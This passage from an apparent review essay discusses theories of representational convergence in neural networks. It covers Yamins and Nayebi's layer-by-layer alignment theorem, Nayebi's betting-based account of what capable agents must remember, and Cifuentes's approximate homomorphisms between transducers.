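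$$b + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_j(x)),$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the sum that reaches unit $j$ of the layer before and $v_j$ holds the unit's outgoing weights. If the last layers agree up to an affine map, the two networks write the same function as two such expressions. Yamins and Nayebi prove that for minimal networks, apart from a set of exceptional weights with probability zero, the terms of the two expressions must then match one by one. The units of the previous layer therefore pair off. That layer is now aligned too, and the same argument applies to the layer before it.

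Minimal here means that no unit in a layer is redundant, for instance because it duplicates another. Without this condition, a network could have extra layers that pass their input on unchanged, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$. If network A had such layers near the beginning and B had them near the end, the two could give the same outputs even though their layers didn't correspond.

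Small errors in the last layer can grow on the way back. If each step can multiply the error by at most $L$, and two axes count as matched when they agree with accuracy $\theta$, the matched share $s$ steps back is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 L^{2s}}{(1-\theta)^2 d},$$

where $e$ is the error in the last layer. With 64 units, $L = 2$ and $\theta = 0.9$, guaranteeing that half the units match one step back requires an error below 0.28. For five steps back, it has to be below 0.018.

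In transformers, the theory predicts matching axes for the units inside the feed-forward blocks but not for the residual stream, which would explain why Kapoor and colleagues found none there.

### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains probably have to converge if they are minimal solutions to hard tasks. How far this applies to actual networks depends on whether they are minimal and whether their last layers align.

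Nobody has measured $m/d$ in a trained network. Yamins and Nayebi guess that it is moderate or high. They rightly note that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of its units, and they cite the steady gains from larger language models as a sign that these models use their added capacity. But those gains don't rule out redundancy, such as the separate copies of addition that Csordás and colleagues found. One could estimate $m$ by training the same network with ever narrower layers until its error rises.

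Existing measurements of matching units don't suggest a high ratio. The theory predicts matches in the feed-forward blocks, but only a few percent of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons recur across seeds. GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function than the ReLU, but Yamins and Nayebi expect the theory to extend to such functions. In the models that Dravid and colleagues compared, the share of matched units fell as the networks grew.

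An image experiment by Thobani and colleagues, which Yamins and Nayebi present as support for zippering, is also ambiguous. In networks trained from different seeds, the sums in corresponding layers were nearly linearly related. The relation was much weaker after the nonlinearity, then strong again in the next layer's sums. The recovery fits the theory, but the drop doesn't fit full strong alignment, because units that differ only by a positive factor still do so after a ReLU. Either the alignment before the nonlinearity wasn't close enough for the theorem, or the task required only some of the units.

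Similar performance isn't enough to align the last layer, as Nielsen and colleagues' constructed networks and the modular addition networks with different frequencies show. Without that alignment, the backward argument can't begin. Matching all the logits closely, as in distillation, would come much nearer to the required condition than matching the error.

Even the exceptions with probability zero may matter, because that probability assumes that weights are spread over the whole space of possible values, and training doesn't choose them that way. For example, in Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, the solutions with the smallest gradient penalty satisfy an exact equation relating activations to error signals, which randomly chosen weights would almost never satisfy. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favor the exceptions to their theorem, but they leave the question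 open.

The theory is even harder to apply to brains, because the theorems compare two solutions to one task, and Shen and colleagues' photograph viewers weren't solving the same task as an image classifier or a language model. Aligned axes also don't guarantee a high CKA. If two networks have the same two uncorrelated axes, but one network has nine copies of the first, their linear CKA is only 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing such duplicates before comparing.

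### Predicting through bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent must represent to act well, whatever its architecture. He reduces prediction to bets. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as "go left twice and see a door". The agent bets on whether the outcome will occur, then carries out the actions. Its regret is how far its success rate falls below the best achievable rate, as a fraction of that best rate.

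If the more likely result has probability $p$ and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, the regret is

$$\delta = w\,\frac{2p - 1}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.8$, this is $0.75\,w$. An agent with an average regret of 3% on tests at least this predictable therefore makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. On tests close to a coin flip, the wrong bet adds almost no regret, so we can infer very little from regret about how often the agent makes it.

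When the agent can't see the whole situation, betting with low regret requires its memory to keep the differences between histories that matter for confident predictions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each at least 80% likely to be right. If both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state, it makes the same bet after each, and its average regret over the two is at least 37.5%. With an average regret of 3% overall, this can happen in at most 8% of cases when the pair of histories and the test are chosen at random.

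Simple bets don't reveal the probabilities, since an agent should bet the same way whether an outcome's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches to the lottery shows how likely it considers the outcome. With no regret and ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, an observer can recover the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05.

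Richens and colleagues showed in 2025 that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from a capable agent's choices. According to Nayebi, their result applies to environments that the agent sees completely, and it assumes the agent is competent at every goal, however unusual. His version for such environments needs only low average regret and allows agents that choose partly at random. In it, the agent bets on how often an action will lead from one state to another in $n$ attempts. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 3%, the error in the reconstructed probabilities averages at most about 0.06. His results about memory extend the approach to partly hidden environments, which Richens and colleagues had left open. But in those environments, low regret on simple bets shows only that the agent must keep certain distinctions in memory, which isn't enough for a full reconstruction.

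### Modular information without modules

Three corollaries add structure to the tests. Each assumes low regret on pairs of histories that look the same at the end but require opposite confident bets on some test.

| Corollary | Added assumptions | What the memory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Informational modularity | The tests fall into separate blocks, and each block has tests that require opposite confident bets for some pairs | Keep the distinctions that each block tests |
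| Regime tracking | A hidden regime determines which tests are likely, and the conflicting pairs come from different regimes | Distinguish those regimes |
| Convergence | Two agents face the same tests with regret approaching zero; neither memory keeps distinctions that affect no confident bet; the tests can expose every remaining distinction | Match the other agent's memory up to a one-to-one relabelling |

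The corollary on "informational modularity" shows only that information about each block of tests must be present in memory. It doesn't imply separate parts in the weights, or even in memory. Suppose one block of tests asks about a bit $a$ and another about a bit $b$. An agent could store the single number $2a + b$, which runs from 0 to 3, and answer both kinds of question perfectly. An agent that stored its entire history would also meet the condition. Testing for functional modules still requires lesions or masks.

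The guarantee is also weak for rare tasks. If a block makes up a tenth of all tests, an overall average regret of 3% allows conflicts in up to 80% of the block's cases. Lowering that limit to 8% would require an overall average regret of 0.3%.

The convergence corollary depends heavily on minimality. If each agent's memory must keep every distinction that matters and no others, both agents have to sort histories into the same groups. Only their labels for the groups can differ, but the mapping between labels can be arbitrarily complicated, so distances between memory states need not match, and a linear probe trained on one agent need not work on the other. Real networks often keep more information than the task requires, such as traces of the order of moves in Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks.

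### Nearly equal behavior in transducers

Nayebi's agents reach exact convergence only as their regret approaches zero. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines systems that behave similarly but not identically. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives inputs and produces probabilistic outputs. Two transducers can behave identically but have different states, for example when one has two copies of a state that the other has once.

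Cifuentes compares them through approximate homomorphisms. Such a map sends each state of one transducer to a state of the other, so that the next output and the next state have nearly the same probabilities in both. If every transducer with a given behavior maps onto one common transducer with a small error, they share a structure. Whether they do depends on the type of transducer:

- Standard transducers, with no restriction on their states, need not share any structure. For one simple behavior, no common transducer works with an error below 0.5, on a scale where 1 allows any map at all.
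- Linear transducers represent their state as a vector, and each pair of input and output multiplies it by a matrix. If a finite number of dimensions is enough for some behavior, the smallest linear transducers for all sufficiently similar behaviors map onto a common one. The error is at most proportional to the difference in behavior.
- Predictive transducers have states that reveal nothing about the future beyond what the past inputs and outputs already do. The smallest one groups histories that lead to the same predictions, much like the minimal memory in Nayebi's corollary.

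Similar behavior forces predictive transducers to share structure only if similarity is measured strictly. Suppose two systems behave the same except after one history, which occurs once in a million runs and leads to completely different futures. By an ordinary measure, they are almost identical, but the states they reach after that history have nothing in common. Cifuentes therefore compares predictions after every possible history, however rare. If the largest difference is less than half the smallest gap between any two states' predictions, the structure of one system carries over to the other. The gap is 1/6 in his three-state example, so the predictions must differ by less than 1/12. Nielsen and colleagues' networks depend on the same weakness in the usual measures.

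These results apply to neural networks only if their hidden layers contain transducers of the right type. The best evidence that they do is Shai and colleagues' finding that transformers represent beliefs about a hidden process. The rule for updating those beliefs is a linear transducer if its rescaling step is left out. Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has looked for the smallest linear transducer in a network, and he suggests training models on data from a known transducer. If two models contained that transducer, a linear map should translate between their internal states, even if their predictions differed slightly.
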